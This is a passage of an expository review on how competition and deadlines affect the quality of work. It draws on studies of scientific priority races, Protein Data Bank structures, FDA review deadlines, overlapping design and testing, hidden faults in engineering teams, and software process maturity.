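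If a launch ruins the market immediately, the leader suffers as much as the follower, which ought to make the leader careful. Suppose a first product of quality x destroys the market at launch with probability e^(−x), so that better products are safer, and the second product carries no such risk. A leader that nobody could overtake would now wait until 1.32, when the chance of ruin is 27%. But the danger reduces the leader's and the follower's expected profits in the same proportion, so their profit curves still cross at 0.78. After that date each firm wants to be first, so the launch happens at 0.78, with a 46% chance of ruin. The danger therefore delays the launch only from 0.74 to 0.78, and making poor products still more dangerous wouldn't delay it further.

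Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI developers includes a shared loss of this kind, in which a collapse set off by the more advanced firm permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than launching a product, so a firm that stays behind is exposed for as long as its rival keeps developing it.

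## Competition to be first and the quality of finished work

The firms in these timing games can see each other launch, but many developers keep their work secret until they release it, so they must decide how long to keep improving it without knowing how close a rival is, or whether there is one. In a priority race, whoever announces a result first gets all or most of the credit. Much of the evidence on such races comes from science, where economists can sometimes measure the quality of the finished work.

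### Racing against a hidden rival

Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti developed the basic model in *Researcher's Dilemma* (2015; journal version 2017). Two researchers each have a breakthrough at a random time and keep it secret. A breakthrough is worth nothing at first but gains value as the researcher works on it, so each must decide how long to develop it before publishing. The first to publish takes the whole reward, and the other doesn't know there was a competitor until then.

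Let L(m) be the value of being first with work that has matured for a time m, discounted back to the day of the breakthrough. L(m) rises to a peak and then falls, because further improvements eventually become too small to justify the delay. A researcher without a rival would publish at the peak.

Now suppose the rival publishes at a constant rate of λ a year. Waiting a short time dt longer adds L′(m)dt to the value of the work. It also brings a chance of λdt that the rival publishes first, in which case the researcher loses L(m). The researcher should stop when the gain equals the expected loss:

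L′(m) = λL(m), or L′(m)/L(m) = λ

Researchers should publish once the percentage gain from further work has fallen to the chance of being beaten in the same period. The size of the reward doesn't affect when they should publish, because doubling it doubles both the gain from waiting and the possible loss.

Suppose, for example, that quality after m years is 1 − e^(−km). With k = 1, quality reaches 0.63 after one year and 0.86 after two, then slowly approaches a perfect 1. If the reward is proportional to quality and the discount rate is 10% a year, the researcher publishes when quality reaches k/(k + 0.1 + λ).

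| Rival's breakthroughs per year (λ) | Speed of development (k) | Years spent maturing | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

When researchers get better at making discoveries, quality falls, because each is more likely to have a rival close behind. Adding a second rival has the same effect as making the first one twice as inventive. When researchers get better at developing their discoveries, quality rises, because each month they spend at risk of being beaten now improves the work more. They may spend less time on a discovery and still produce something better, as in the fourth row. If both abilities double, quality hardly changes. Tools that make everyone more productive can therefore raise or lower quality, depending on which stage they speed up.

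Secrecy protects quality in this model, because if both researchers knew they had made the breakthrough at the same moment, neither could risk waiting.

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, when two competing researchers differ in ability, the more inventive one takes more time over each idea because the rival is less of a threat. The less inventive one hurries more as the gap widens. Bobtcheff and colleagues suggest that this may explain what happened after many highly skilled Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States after 1992. American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped most with those of the newcomers published less, and their papers received fewer citations. This pattern fits the model, but it doesn't show that these mathematicians cut their work short.

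### Why important projects attract hurried work

In this model, valuable projects are no more rushed than others because the size of the reward cancels out. Hill and Stein added an earlier step in which scientists invest in getting a project started, and invest more when it promises more recognition. Valuable projects are therefore more likely to have rivals, so scientists rush them more.

Suppose the rival has started the same project with probability g, at some time within Δ years before or after. If the loser receives a share s of the winner's credit, a scientist stops when

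Q′/Q = r + g(1 − s)/(Δ(2 − g(1 − s)))

where Q is quality and r is the discount rate. Without a rival, the second term is zero and the scientist works until quality improves no faster than the discount rate. Hill and Stein show that this is also the best stopping point for society, which doesn't care who finishes first.

The mechanism can work even when quality doesn't depend directly on time. Hill and Stein describe a similar model by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in which researchers choose their sample size. Larger samples take longer to collect, so competition leads to smaller samples and less reliable results.

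### Evidence from the Protein Data Bank

Hill and Stein tested their model on structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A scientist grows crystals of a protein, exposes them to X-rays and fits a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more careful fitting make the molecular model more accurate, but both take time.

Most journals require scientists to deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive checks how detailed the data are, how well the model fits them and how many of the model's angles are implausible. Hill and Stein combined these three scores into a quality index, which scientists can't inflate by describing their work favourably. The sample contained 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

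Hill and Stein also needed to estimate how important each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. They predicted each structure's citations over three years from more than 4,000 characteristics known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in how structures rank by citations, but scientists choosing a project can't foresee its citations exactly either.

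They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race (roughly 10% versus 6%). A race counted only if the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. Scientists completed the high-potential structures more than two months faster, and the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 25th percentile.

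Projects by the same laboratory head showed a similar pattern, so the lower quality wasn't due to careless scientists choosing important proteins. The evidence on time is weaker. Hill and Stein could measure only the period from the X-ray experiment to the deposit, which leaves out growing the crystals, often the longest step. The difference in time was also no longer statistically significant when they compared projects by the same laboratory head.

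### Competition or harder problems

Important proteins may be harder to solve well. Adjusting for molecule size reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10%, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other laboratories, so they have less reason to care about being first.

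Quality also fell with a protein's potential in the public groups' work, but less steeply, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference between the two slopes, which amounts to 0.4 standard deviations between the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential. They consider this conservative because the public groups may also care a little about being first.

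The public groups also deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, largely because they often did so without writing a paper first, and the structures were no lower in quality. A faster organisation isn't necessarily less careful, since it may have dropped a task that had nothing to do with quality.

One of Hill and Stein's results fits the theory less well. Structures that ended up in a race took about five months less than others of similar size, but their quality was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein point out that an observed race is a poor measure of what scientists feared while they were working. But this error should weaken the measured effects of racing on time and quality in roughly the same proportion, so it doesn't fully explain why only the effect on quality disappeared. Better laboratories may enter more races, which would hide a loss of quality. The effect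 of racing on quality may also be smaller than the other comparisons suggest.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they surveyed structural biologists about imaginary projects and varied the descriptions at random. Of those they contacted, 309 completed the survey. Those who read that their project would suit a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for a project suited to a middling one. In a second scenario, those who read that a rival was very unlikely expected to need 17 months to finish, compared with 11 months for those who read that one was very likely.

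The second group's index of planned checks was also lower, but by only 3.4%. Plans to repeat the main experiment or run additional ones fell by 5% to 10%. These scientists evidently thought they could save a third of the time while keeping most of their checks. They may have been too optimistic, or reluctant to admit to cutting corners. Results were similar in most of the other fields Hill and Stein surveyed, from ecology to optics, although only about 8% of the nearly 100,000 researchers they contacted responded.

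### What the hurry cost

Hill and Stein found that about three quarters of the quality gap they attributed to racing disappeared when they replaced each structure with the best version anyone had deposited since. On average, the best version came 4.1 years after the first.

The repairs were expensive because a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Hill and Stein give the example of a team that could reach a good resolution in a year but publishes a coarser structure after six months. Another team must then spend a full year to reach the resolution that the first team could have reached with six more months. Together the two teams spend eighteen months on a year's work, and the second team does the extra six months.

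Hill and Stein estimate that such repetition, at $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. This central range reflects only uncertainty about which repeated structures to count. Their wider range, $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion, also allows the cost per structure to vary between $80,000 and $160,000.

The lower figures are easier to defend. They include only the roughly 19,000 repeats that pass Hill and Stein's strictest test of improvement, while the upper figures include all of the nearly 55,000 repeats, most of which did not improve quality. Even the lower figures depend on the assumption that nobody would have repeated these structures without a race. But none of the estimates includes the harm to researchers who had to wait for a good structure, for example to design a drug.

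Hill and Stein don't conclude that science should have less competition, since competition may also encourage effort and early disclosure. Their results are about work that others can inspect and replace, not irreversible harms.

### How much the loser loses

In the stopping condition, the pressure to hurry depends on how much worse it is to finish second. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this for 1,611 races in the same archive. Losing teams were only 2.6% less likely than winners to publish their work and received 21% fewer citations. They therefore got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in a patent race model the loser gets nothing.

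Scientists overestimated both the risk of a rival publishing first and the harm it would do them. Hill and Stein asked 915 scientists to imagine that they had just submitted a paper. On average, they estimated a 25% chance that a rival would publish first, compared with about 3% in the archive's records. They expected that, if this happened, their paper would receive 59% fewer citations than the winner's.

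The following results show how much such beliefs could matter. They come from applying Hill and Stein's stopping condition to the earlier quality curve with k = 1, a discount rate of 10%, and an even chance that a rival has started the same project within a year before or after.

| Loser's credit, relative to the winner's | Years spent maturing | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 79%, as measured | 2.01 | 0.87 |
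| 41%, as scientists expected | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| 0% | 1.20 | 0.70 |

In this example, scientists who expect to lose 59% of the citations give up almost three times as much quality as scientists who know the true figure. Accurate information about what happens to losers could therefore slow a race even if the rewards stayed the same.

Changing the rewards should also help, and some journals now promise to treat a paper the same whether or not another team has just published the result. It was once the custom in structural biology to leave a protein alone after another team announced that it had crystallised it, so the first team usually had no rival. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

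### Deadlines without rivals

People also rush when nobody is competing with them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has no rivals, but it has had review deadlines since a law passed in 1992.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, examined whether drugs approved close to a deadline had more safety problems later. According to Harvard Magazine, they used approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 and looked for problems such as withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the most severe kind. Of 97 drugs approved within two months of their deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems Later*).

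These percentages rest on only 21 drugs with problems, 14 of them approved near the deadline. The FDA disputed the result, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The agency's own statistics showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carpenter and colleagues rechecked their figures and stood by them. A later study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards.

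Neither result proves that haste was the cause. Reviewers may take longest over the drugs they doubt most, and those drugs would then be both closer to the deadline and more likely to have problems later. Carpenter said that nobody could point to a single drug and show that another two months would have made a difference.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, even without explicit quotas or incentives. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice the share an even spread would give. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

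They propose that officials want to finish pending applications before a break and so review them less strictly. Reviewers could also be leaving certain kinds of drugs until the end of the year. According to NRI Digital's *When deadlines turn deadly*, the study adjusted for what each drug treats, the size of its market and whether it had priority status. These adjustments make the alternative explanation less likely, but they can't rule it out.

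A deadline can reduce quality as much as a rival can. In the first example, a researcher facing a rival with λ = 0.5 publishes after 0.98 years with a quality of 0.63, and a researcher with no rival but a one-year deadline also reaches 0.63. However, a deadline affects only projects that would otherwise have run past it, and finished projects bunch just before the date, whereas a hidden rival who could publish on any day shortens all projects and causes no such bunching.

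Deadline pressure and competitive pressure also have different remedies. Whoever sets a deadline can move it, or hire more people to meet it, as Carpenter and colleagues recommended for the FDA, according to Psychiatric Times. Moving a private deadline does not protect a researcher from a rival, who may still publish first. Companies often face both pressures at once, because managers may choose a launch date with a competitor in mind. If they keep that date after the competitor drops out, the work is still rushed.

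## Overlapping design with testing and the rework it causes

A firm pressed by rivals or deadlines can sometimes save time without skipping any work by overlapping stages of a project. Engineers traditionally finished designing a product before anyone worked out how to make or test it. In concurrent engineering, the later stage starts before the earlier one ends, using preliminary information. A test team might build its equipment from draft drawings and try out an early prototype while the designers are still changing the product.

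Testing draft designs before the final design is ready saves calendar time as long as the drafts are right. When they are wrong, the test team has to repeat some of its work, which is called rework. With enough rework, the project finishes later than if the team had waited for the final design.

### How fast a design settles and what a change costs

*A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) presents an influential method for deciding when to overlap two stages, and applies it to electronic pagers and car doors. The method uses evolution, which is how fast the information from the earlier stage settles, and sensitivity, which is how long the later stage needs to absorb a change in that information.

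Designers of a door handle, for example, at first know only that its depth will lie within some range, which they gradually narrow to a single value. Evolution is fast if most of the narrowing happens early. Sensitivity is high if the toolmakers, who have already begun work on the dies that press the door, must start again each time the range narrows. Evolution can be fast or slow and sensitivity high or low, which gives four cases.

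| Design information settles | Cost of a change to the later stage | What to do | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Low | Start early on drafts and repeat work as they change | Iterative overlap |
| Early | High | Freeze the design early, then start on final information | Preemptive overlap |
| Early | Low | Do some of both | Distributive overlap |
| Late | High | Split the information up, and start only on parts that settle early or are cheap to change | Divisive overlap |

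In the last case, if no part of the information qualifies, the later stage should wait.

Freezing a design early avoids rework, but the designers must commit to a handle depth before they know which is best. Krishnan and colleagues count this early commitment as a loss of quality, and buyers get a slightly worse door even though nobody made a mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose design takes 20 weeks and testing takes 10. (How long testing ought to last is a separate decision.) If testing starts only when the design is finished, the project takes 30 weeks. If it starts o weeks earlier, and the overlap causes k × o² weeks of rework, the project takes

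Total = 30 − o + k × o²

The square comes from a model in *Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1998). In its simplest version, design changes arrive at a steady rate, and each one causes more rework the later it comes in testing. A longer overlap therefore brings more changes and more rework per change, on average. Suppose the design changes once a week, and each change causes a tenth of a week of rework for every week of testing already done. A 10-week overlap then brings about ten changes that average half a week of rework each. The total is 5 weeks, so k is 0.05. If each change causes four times as much rework, k is 0.2.

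| Weeks of overlap | Total weeks, k = 0.05 | Total weeks, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2.5 | 27.8 | 28.75 |
| 5 | 26.25 | 30 |
| 7.5 | 25.3 | 33.75 |
| 10 | 25 | 40 |

With k = 0.05, the firm finishes soonest if it overlaps all 10 weeks of testing with design. With k = 0.2, the best overlap is only 2.5 weeks, which saves 1.25 weeks. In general, the best overlap is 1/(2k) weeks. An overlap twice as long saves nothing, and a still longer one delays the project. A manager who overlaps all of the testing with design because a rival is close may therefore fall behind.

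The example assumes that the design changes at a constant rate. Loch and Terwiesch also let the rate rise or fall over the design period. The following results keep the kind of change that causes more rework, and a total of 20 changes on average, but vary when the changes come.

| Rate of design changes | Best overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily to zero | 7.1 weeks | 25.3 weeks |
| Constant | 2.5 weeks | 28.75 weeks |
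| Rises steadily from zero | 1.3 weeks | 29.4 weeks |

A team that makes most of its design changes early can overlap design with testing far more, because the design is nearly stable by the time testing starts. The overlap saves this team almost 5 weeks, compared with less than one week for a team that makes most of its changes late.

Data from real projects support this. Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, analysed 140 completed projects from several electronics industries worldwide and found that overlap shortened projects more when the organisation could resolve uncertainty early. Very few earlier studies of particular industries had confirmed statistically that overlap saves time at all. Firms choose how much to overlap, though, so part of the pattern may come from well-run firms that both settle their designs early and handle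 overlap well. The result also covers only completion time, not how overlap affected the products.

### Meetings, planning and money

So far the testers have heard about each design change at once. In practice somebody has to call a meeting, and meetings take time too. Loch and Terwiesch showed that the two teams should meet as soon as a certain number of changes has piled up. That number is

√(2 × time per meeting × changes per week ÷ cost of a change per week of testing done)

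With k = 0.05 and meetings that each take a fifth of a week, the teams should meet about once every two weeks. Meetings and late news together take up about 0.15 weeks for every week of overlap. This reduces the best overlap from 10 weeks to 8.5 and lengthens the project from 25 weeks to 26.4. The teams should meet more often when changes are more frequent or more damaging.

The teams can also reduce the number of later changes by meeting before design begins to agree on proven parts and rule out designs that would be hard to test. Loch and Terwiesch found that a firm should usually either plan thoroughly and overlap fully, or skip the planning and overlap little or not at all, because planning and a long overlap are each worthwhile only when combined. A firm that tries a little of each may see its projects slow down and wrongly conclude that neither works. *Cooperative Planning, Uncertainty,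 and Managerial Control in Concurrent Design* offers some support for planning. In its survey of 120 projects that redesigned business processes and the software for them, joint planning by the two sides was associated with less rework.

Rework also costs money. It can take up as much as half of a company's engineering capacity, according to *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002). *Time-Cost Trade-Offs in Overlapped Product Development* (Roemer, Ahmadi and Wang, 2000) treats overlap as a way to save time at extra cost, and presents an algorithm for choosing how much time to save. In the paper's model, the probability of rework depends on the length of the overlap.

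The example with k = 0.05 shows why the fastest schedule is rarely the best one. The first 5 weeks of overlap shorten the schedule by 3.75 weeks and cause 1.25 weeks of rework, while the next 5 shorten it by only 1.25 weeks and cause 3.75 weeks of rework. If a week of delay costs the firm as much as a week of rework, it should overlap design and testing by 5 weeks and finish in 26.25 weeks.

If a rival appears and a week of delay becomes three times as costly, the best overlap rises to 7.5 weeks. The firm finishes about a week sooner but does more than twice as much rework. As delay becomes even more costly, the best overlap moves closer to 10 weeks, which gives the fastest schedule. It never exceeds 10 weeks, because more overlap would no longer save time.

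### Why projects stall near the end

Loch and Terwiesch assume that engineers keep working until the product meets a fixed standard, so in their model overlap can waste time but can't make the product worse. Ford and Sterman (2003), in *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, dropped this assumption and simulated projects in which some faults go unnoticed.

They drew on fieldwork at a leading semiconductor company, where they followed two chip projects they call Python and Rattlesnake. Rattlesnake had a 34-week schedule that allowed for no repeated work. At the deadline it appeared to be 79% complete. Tests of the first prototype then revealed major problems, tests of the second revealed more, and the project ended in week 81. Python was due in week 39, when it was 73% complete, and finished in week 69.

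Both are cases of the 90% syndrome, in which a project reaches about 90% completion on schedule, then stalls and ends up taking about twice as long as planned. The syndrome is also common in software, construction and consumer electronics. A senior manager at one company told Ford and Sterman that the firm could predict a finishing date "plus or minus a project". The average project there took 225% of its planned time.

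The stall comes from the way firms count progress. They count a task as finished once the team approves it, even if it has a fault that nobody has found yet. When stages overlap a lot, other teams have already built on the task by the time someone finds the fault. The task then has to go back to the team that did it, and every later stage has to redo its part. Extra staff don't help much, because these steps must happen in order. Ford and Sterman reproduced Python's stall in a simulation that gave the project ample resources.

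They then varied the overlap. Raising it by half shortened the simulated project by 22%. A further increase of the same size shortened it by only another 6%, and increases beyond that barely shortened it. The first increase also raised the errors that reached the customer from 5% to 6.7% of all the project's work. These errors included defects and features that worked as designed but weren't what the customer wanted.

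Surprisingly, total work fell, from 1.55 to 1.27 times what a project without mistakes would need. Ford and Sterman explain that faults got further through the project before anyone found them, so each round of correction took longer. A manager who watched only the schedule and the budget would have thought the extra overlap was a complete success.

The rise in errors comes partly from Ford and Sterman's assumption that checks become less effective as overlap increases. They based this on interviews in which engineers at a large manufacturer admitted that under time pressure they did a less thorough analysis of how parts could fail, or put it off until the second prototype. The interviews make the direction of the effect believable, but the sizes come from a simulation that Ford and Sterman fitted to a single chip project.

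### Why teams hide faults

People sometimes hide faults they have found. At a large defence contractor, the heads of the project teams met every week, and all of them hid that their part was behind schedule. The meetings were known as the liars' club, and Ford and Sterman (2003) named their companion paper, *The Liar's Club*, after them.

Each team leader hoped that another would have to admit a problem first. The schedule would then slip, and the others could use the extra time to fix their own problems without being blamed. Hiding a fault also spares a team paperwork, keeps senior managers from interfering, and stops the next team from complaining that it has nothing to work on. A leader who exposes another team's faults can expect retaliation, and silence is easy to keep up because the same people work together on one project after another. Engineers at one carmaker learned a related rule,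 which a manager there described as "don't tell someone you have a problem unless you have the solution".

Ford and Sterman estimated that the Python teams concealed about half the faults they found before the final tests. They compared simulations in which the teams hid no faults with simulations in which the teams hid all of them.

| | Nothing hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 62 weeks | 77 weeks |
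| Total work, relative to a project without mistakes | 134% | 200% |
| Errors reaching the customer, as a share of the project | under 1% | 6.8% |

For most of the original 39 weeks, the project with hidden faults appeared to be ahead. Its reported progress later fell for ten weeks as the testers found the faults that the other teams had concealed.

The final testers in the simulation caught every error they could test for and hid none, yet errors still reached the customer. A test can check a chip only against its specification, so if the specification is wrong, the chip can pass every test and still be wrong. Better final testing therefore can't fully make up for errors that go unreported early in the project.

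Overlap and concealment also worsen each other's effects. Raising the overlap by half increased the errors that reached the customer from 1% to 1.4% of the project when nobody hid anything, and from 6.8% to 9.8% when the teams hid everything.

Ford and Sterman recommend rewarding people who report problems early, though they expect the habits behind the liars' club to be hard to change. Technology can help when it makes faults visible to everyone. When Boeing designed the 777 airliner, its engineers used a shared computer model to find places where two systems needed the same space, which made these conflicts harder to hide.

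Missed faults can lengthen a project if they are found before launch, but if they are not, the firm finishes sooner with a worse product. In the example with k = 0.2, an overlap of 5 weeks makes 5 weeks of rework necessary, and the teams might miss or hide half of it. If the missed half is found in the final tests and by then takes twice as long to fix, the project lasts 32.5 weeks, which is longer than with no overlap. If it is not found before launch, the project lasts only 27.5 weeks, but customers receive a product that needs another 2.5 weeks of repairs.

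### The shape of the trade-off

The overlap model also gives a price for each week saved. These are the figures for k = 0.05.

| Weeks saved | Overlap needed | Rework caused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 weeks | 0.06 weeks |
| 2 | 2.3 weeks | 0.25 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 weeks | 0.68 weeks |
| 4 | 5.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

Saving the first week causes almost no rework, saving the fifth adds about 3.5 weeks of it, and no amount of overlap will save a sixth. For small savings of s weeks, the rework is close to k × s², and it rises much faster near the limit. Even if the relationship isn't exactly a square, each further week saved causes more rework than the last whenever changes arrive steadily and later changes take more work to absorb.

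If a fixed share of the necessary rework goes undone, the faults that reach customers follow a curve of the same shape as the rework. A firm under mild pressure then gives up very little quality, while one already close to its fastest schedule gives up a great deal to save a few more days. If checks also get weaker as overlap grows, as Ford and Sterman assume, saving the last few days lowers quality even more. By contrast, the rule that Armstrong and colleagues use for AI teams, capability minus safety, is a straight line.

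## When faster development goes with higher quality

In Ford and Sterman's simulations, a project that saved time by overlapping its stages delivered more errors to the customer. But when researchers compare many firms or projects, the fast ones tend to do better. These findings are compatible because Ford and Sterman changed the pace of a single organisation, while the comparisons are between organisations that work in different ways.

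An organisation's speed–quality frontier is the best quality it can reach at each development speed with its current methods and technology. If it hurries, it moves along this frontier and usually loses quality. But improving its methods shifts the whole frontier, so it may be able to make a better product faster.

### Two firms with different frontiers

Suppose a product developed for t months reaches a quality of 100 − a/t, where a depends on the firm. Firm A, which finds its faults early, has an a of 120, while Firm B, which finds most of its faults at the end, has an a of 360. Firm A normally takes 10 months and Firm B takes 15, but both cut their schedules by a fifth when a rival appears.

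| | Normal schedule | Quality | Shortened schedule | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 months | 88 | 8 months | 85 |
| Firm B | 15 months | 76 | 12 months | 70 |

Firm A is always faster than firm B and its quality is always higher, but both firms lose quality when they hurry. On a straight line fitted to these four projects, quality rises by 1.8 points for each month saved. A manager at B who relied on that line would expect cutting three months to raise quality by about 5 points, but it would actually lower quality by 6.

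If B adopted A's methods, it could launch after 12 months with a quality of 90, sooner and better than its original product. It could also match its old quality of 76 in 5 months, and if a rival were close, it might launch after 4 months with a quality of 70. Better methods raise the quality a firm can reach at a given speed, but competition affects which speed it chooses.

Some firms also work below their frontier. If B spent three of its 15 months waiting for approvals, its product would get only 12 months of real work and reach a quality of 70. If pressure from a rival led B to eliminate the wait, B would finish three months sooner with the same quality.

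### Comparisons between firms and projects

The best-known comparison is Clark and Fujimoto's book *Product Development Performance* (1991), which covers 29 development projects at 20 car makers in Japan, the United States and Europe. A new Japanese car took about 46 months and 1.7 million hours of engineering, while Western projects of similar complexity took about 60 months and 3 million hours. Some of the fast Japanese firms also scored near the top for quality. European luxury car makers scored well too but were slow. Clark and Fujimoto traced much of the difference to organisation, such as giving project managers authority over the whole car and keeping designers and production engineers in constant contact. In terms of the example, the best Japanese firms had a better frontier between speed and quality.

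Kessler and Bierly (2002) found that faster projects had higher product quality in a sample of 75, according to *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020). These are apparently the same projects that Kessler, Bierly and Gopalakrishnan drew from ten large American companies for *Internal vs. external learning in new product development*. *An empirical investigation into methods affecting the quality of new product innovations*, which also covers 75 projects in ten large companies, suggests how these companies achieved both speed and quality. Quality was higher where they rewarded speed, set frequent milestones and had little overlap between stages of development. Frequent milestones give a team more chances to notice a fault before other work depends on it.

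Cankurtaran, Langerak and Griffin (2013), in *Consequences of new product development speed*, combined the results of many such studies. In the version in Cankurtaran's thesis, *Essays On Accelerated Product Development*, the average correlation between development speed and product success was 0.31. If the relationship is linear, speed accounts for about a tenth of the variation in success. Success is also broader than quality. A product can sell well because it came out early in a short sales window, even if it is no better than its rivals. Sales and profits also wouldn't show harm to third parties.

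Sampling and measurement error accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the individual studies' results. The results depended a lot on method, such as whether researchers chose firms at random and whether they measured speed in absolute terms or relative to other projects. Cankurtaran concluded that speed and success may reinforce each other under some conditions and conflict under others.

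The relationship may also be curved, as *New product development speed* found in a survey of 471 projects. The paper argued that the cost of compressing a schedule depends on how uncertain the project is. *When Speeding Concepts to Market Can Be a Mistake*, an older paper on new ventures, argues that whether a pace is too fast depends on what the company is capable of, so a pace that suits one firm could ruin another.

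### Why fast projects might only look better

A correlation of 0.31 doesn't show that speed improves products. Cankurtaran could not tell whether speed makes firms successful or whether firms that are good at developing products also become fast. A successful firm can afford better equipment and more experienced engineers, which may later speed up its work. Easy projects could also produce the correlation, since they tend to finish early and have few faults.

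Many of the studies also rely on managers' own ratings. A manager who is proud of a project may remember it as both fast and good. Suppose actual speed and success were unrelated, but the manager's general feeling about the project accounted for 31% of the variation in each rating. The two ratings would still have a correlation of 0.31, the same as in the meta-analysis.

Survivorship could make the positive correlation between speed and quality too high or too low. Samples of finished products rarely include rushed projects that collapsed before launch, which makes haste look safer than it is. But markets also remove firms that are both slow and bad. If a firm can survive by being either fast or good, many survivors will have only one of these strengths, and a sample of them will show an apparent trade-off even if none exists.

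### Better methods within one firm

A study that follows one firm over time avoids some of these problems. In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (2000), Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter examined 30 software products from a large IT company. They rated its development process on the Capability Maturity Model, a scale from the Software Engineering Institute that runs from improvised work to a process the organisation measures and keeps improving.

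Products developed with a more mature process had higher quality. The process took extra effort, but having fewer defects saved more, so the company finished sooner and with less total work. This contradicts the attitude of some software managers, who had told the Software Engineering Institute, "I'd rather have it wrong than have it late."

Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998) had estimated the savings in an earlier paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*. The company had written 3.5 million lines of code between 1984 and 1996. With process maturity, product size and the vagueness of the requirements held constant, a 1% increase in quality went with a 0.45% shorter development time and 0.61% less effort. If those rates hold over larger changes, a product with twice the quality would take about 27% less time and a third less effort.

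The savings came from less rework, and they extended beyond the programmers. Quality assurance staff had fewer products to reinspect and retest, and senior managers, whose time was expensive, had fewer errors to deal with. Savings in these supporting activities were even larger than in development.

These figures reflect a shift of the frontier, so they don't imply that the company could have gained quality by tightening its deadlines. Each new improvement raised quality by less than the one before, so the largest savings may come early. The figures also come from a single company that pursued process improvement aggressively for twelve years. Over that time its programmers gained experience and presumably got better computers, which may explain some of the gain.

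### Small batches and automated tests

Harter and colleagues found that a better process reduced the number of defects customers discovered, mainly because fewer defects arose during development. They concluded that a company can't achieve quality just by testing the finished product. It has to find faults while they are still cheap to correct, and working in small batches is one way to do so.

Suppose each change to a program has a 2% chance of introducing a fault. If a team releases 20 changes together, there is a 33% chance that the release contains at least one fault, and if it does, the engineers have 20 changes to search. If the team releases the changes one at a time, it introduces just as many faults, but the engineers have only one change to check each time something breaks, and nobody has built anything on top of it yet.

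If every release needs a day of testing by hand, splitting one release into 20 small batches raises testing time from one day to 20. Automated tests remove most of that extra time. Adopting small batches without automated tests may therefore slow a firm down, while adopting both can make it faster and more reliable. A race model would need a separate parameter for this link between speed and quality.

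The same reasoning helps explain a result from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys software professionals. According to *DORA 2025* (2025), the programme's earlier reports found that the best organisations could release software hundreds of times a day and still had lower failure rates than their peers. An organisation that released large, untested batches this often would presumably have constant failures.

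### Putting pressure on a given team

This evidence doesn't show what happens to a team that must go faster with its existing methods. Austin's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) models programmers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. When a task is harder than expected, a programmer can finish late or take a shortcut that may go unnoticed for months, such as leaving out some error checks.

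Managers often try to prevent shortcuts by adding slack to deadlines. Austin showed that slack doesn't always protect quality, and that very aggressive deadlines can eliminate shortcuts. If nearly everyone misses the deadline, managers learn little about a programmer who misses it, so programmers have less reason to hide delays by taking shortcuts. Aggressive deadlines work this way only if managers forgive lateness, which is hard when the deadline is a rival's expected launch.

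Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, used project data from a large international technology firm to test the common belief that moderate pressure helps a team and severe pressure harms it. They found that moderate budget pressure reduced development time and effort, while severe budget pressure increased them. They found no significant pattern of this kind for schedule pressure, possibly because of how clients took part in the projects.

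This work doesn't support the claim that a little schedule pressure is good for software, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for that. Its statistical analysis also held the quality of the finished product constant, so it can't show how much quality a hurried team gives up. Hill and Stein's comparison of protein structures from the same laboratory head comes closer to showing this.

### AI coding tools

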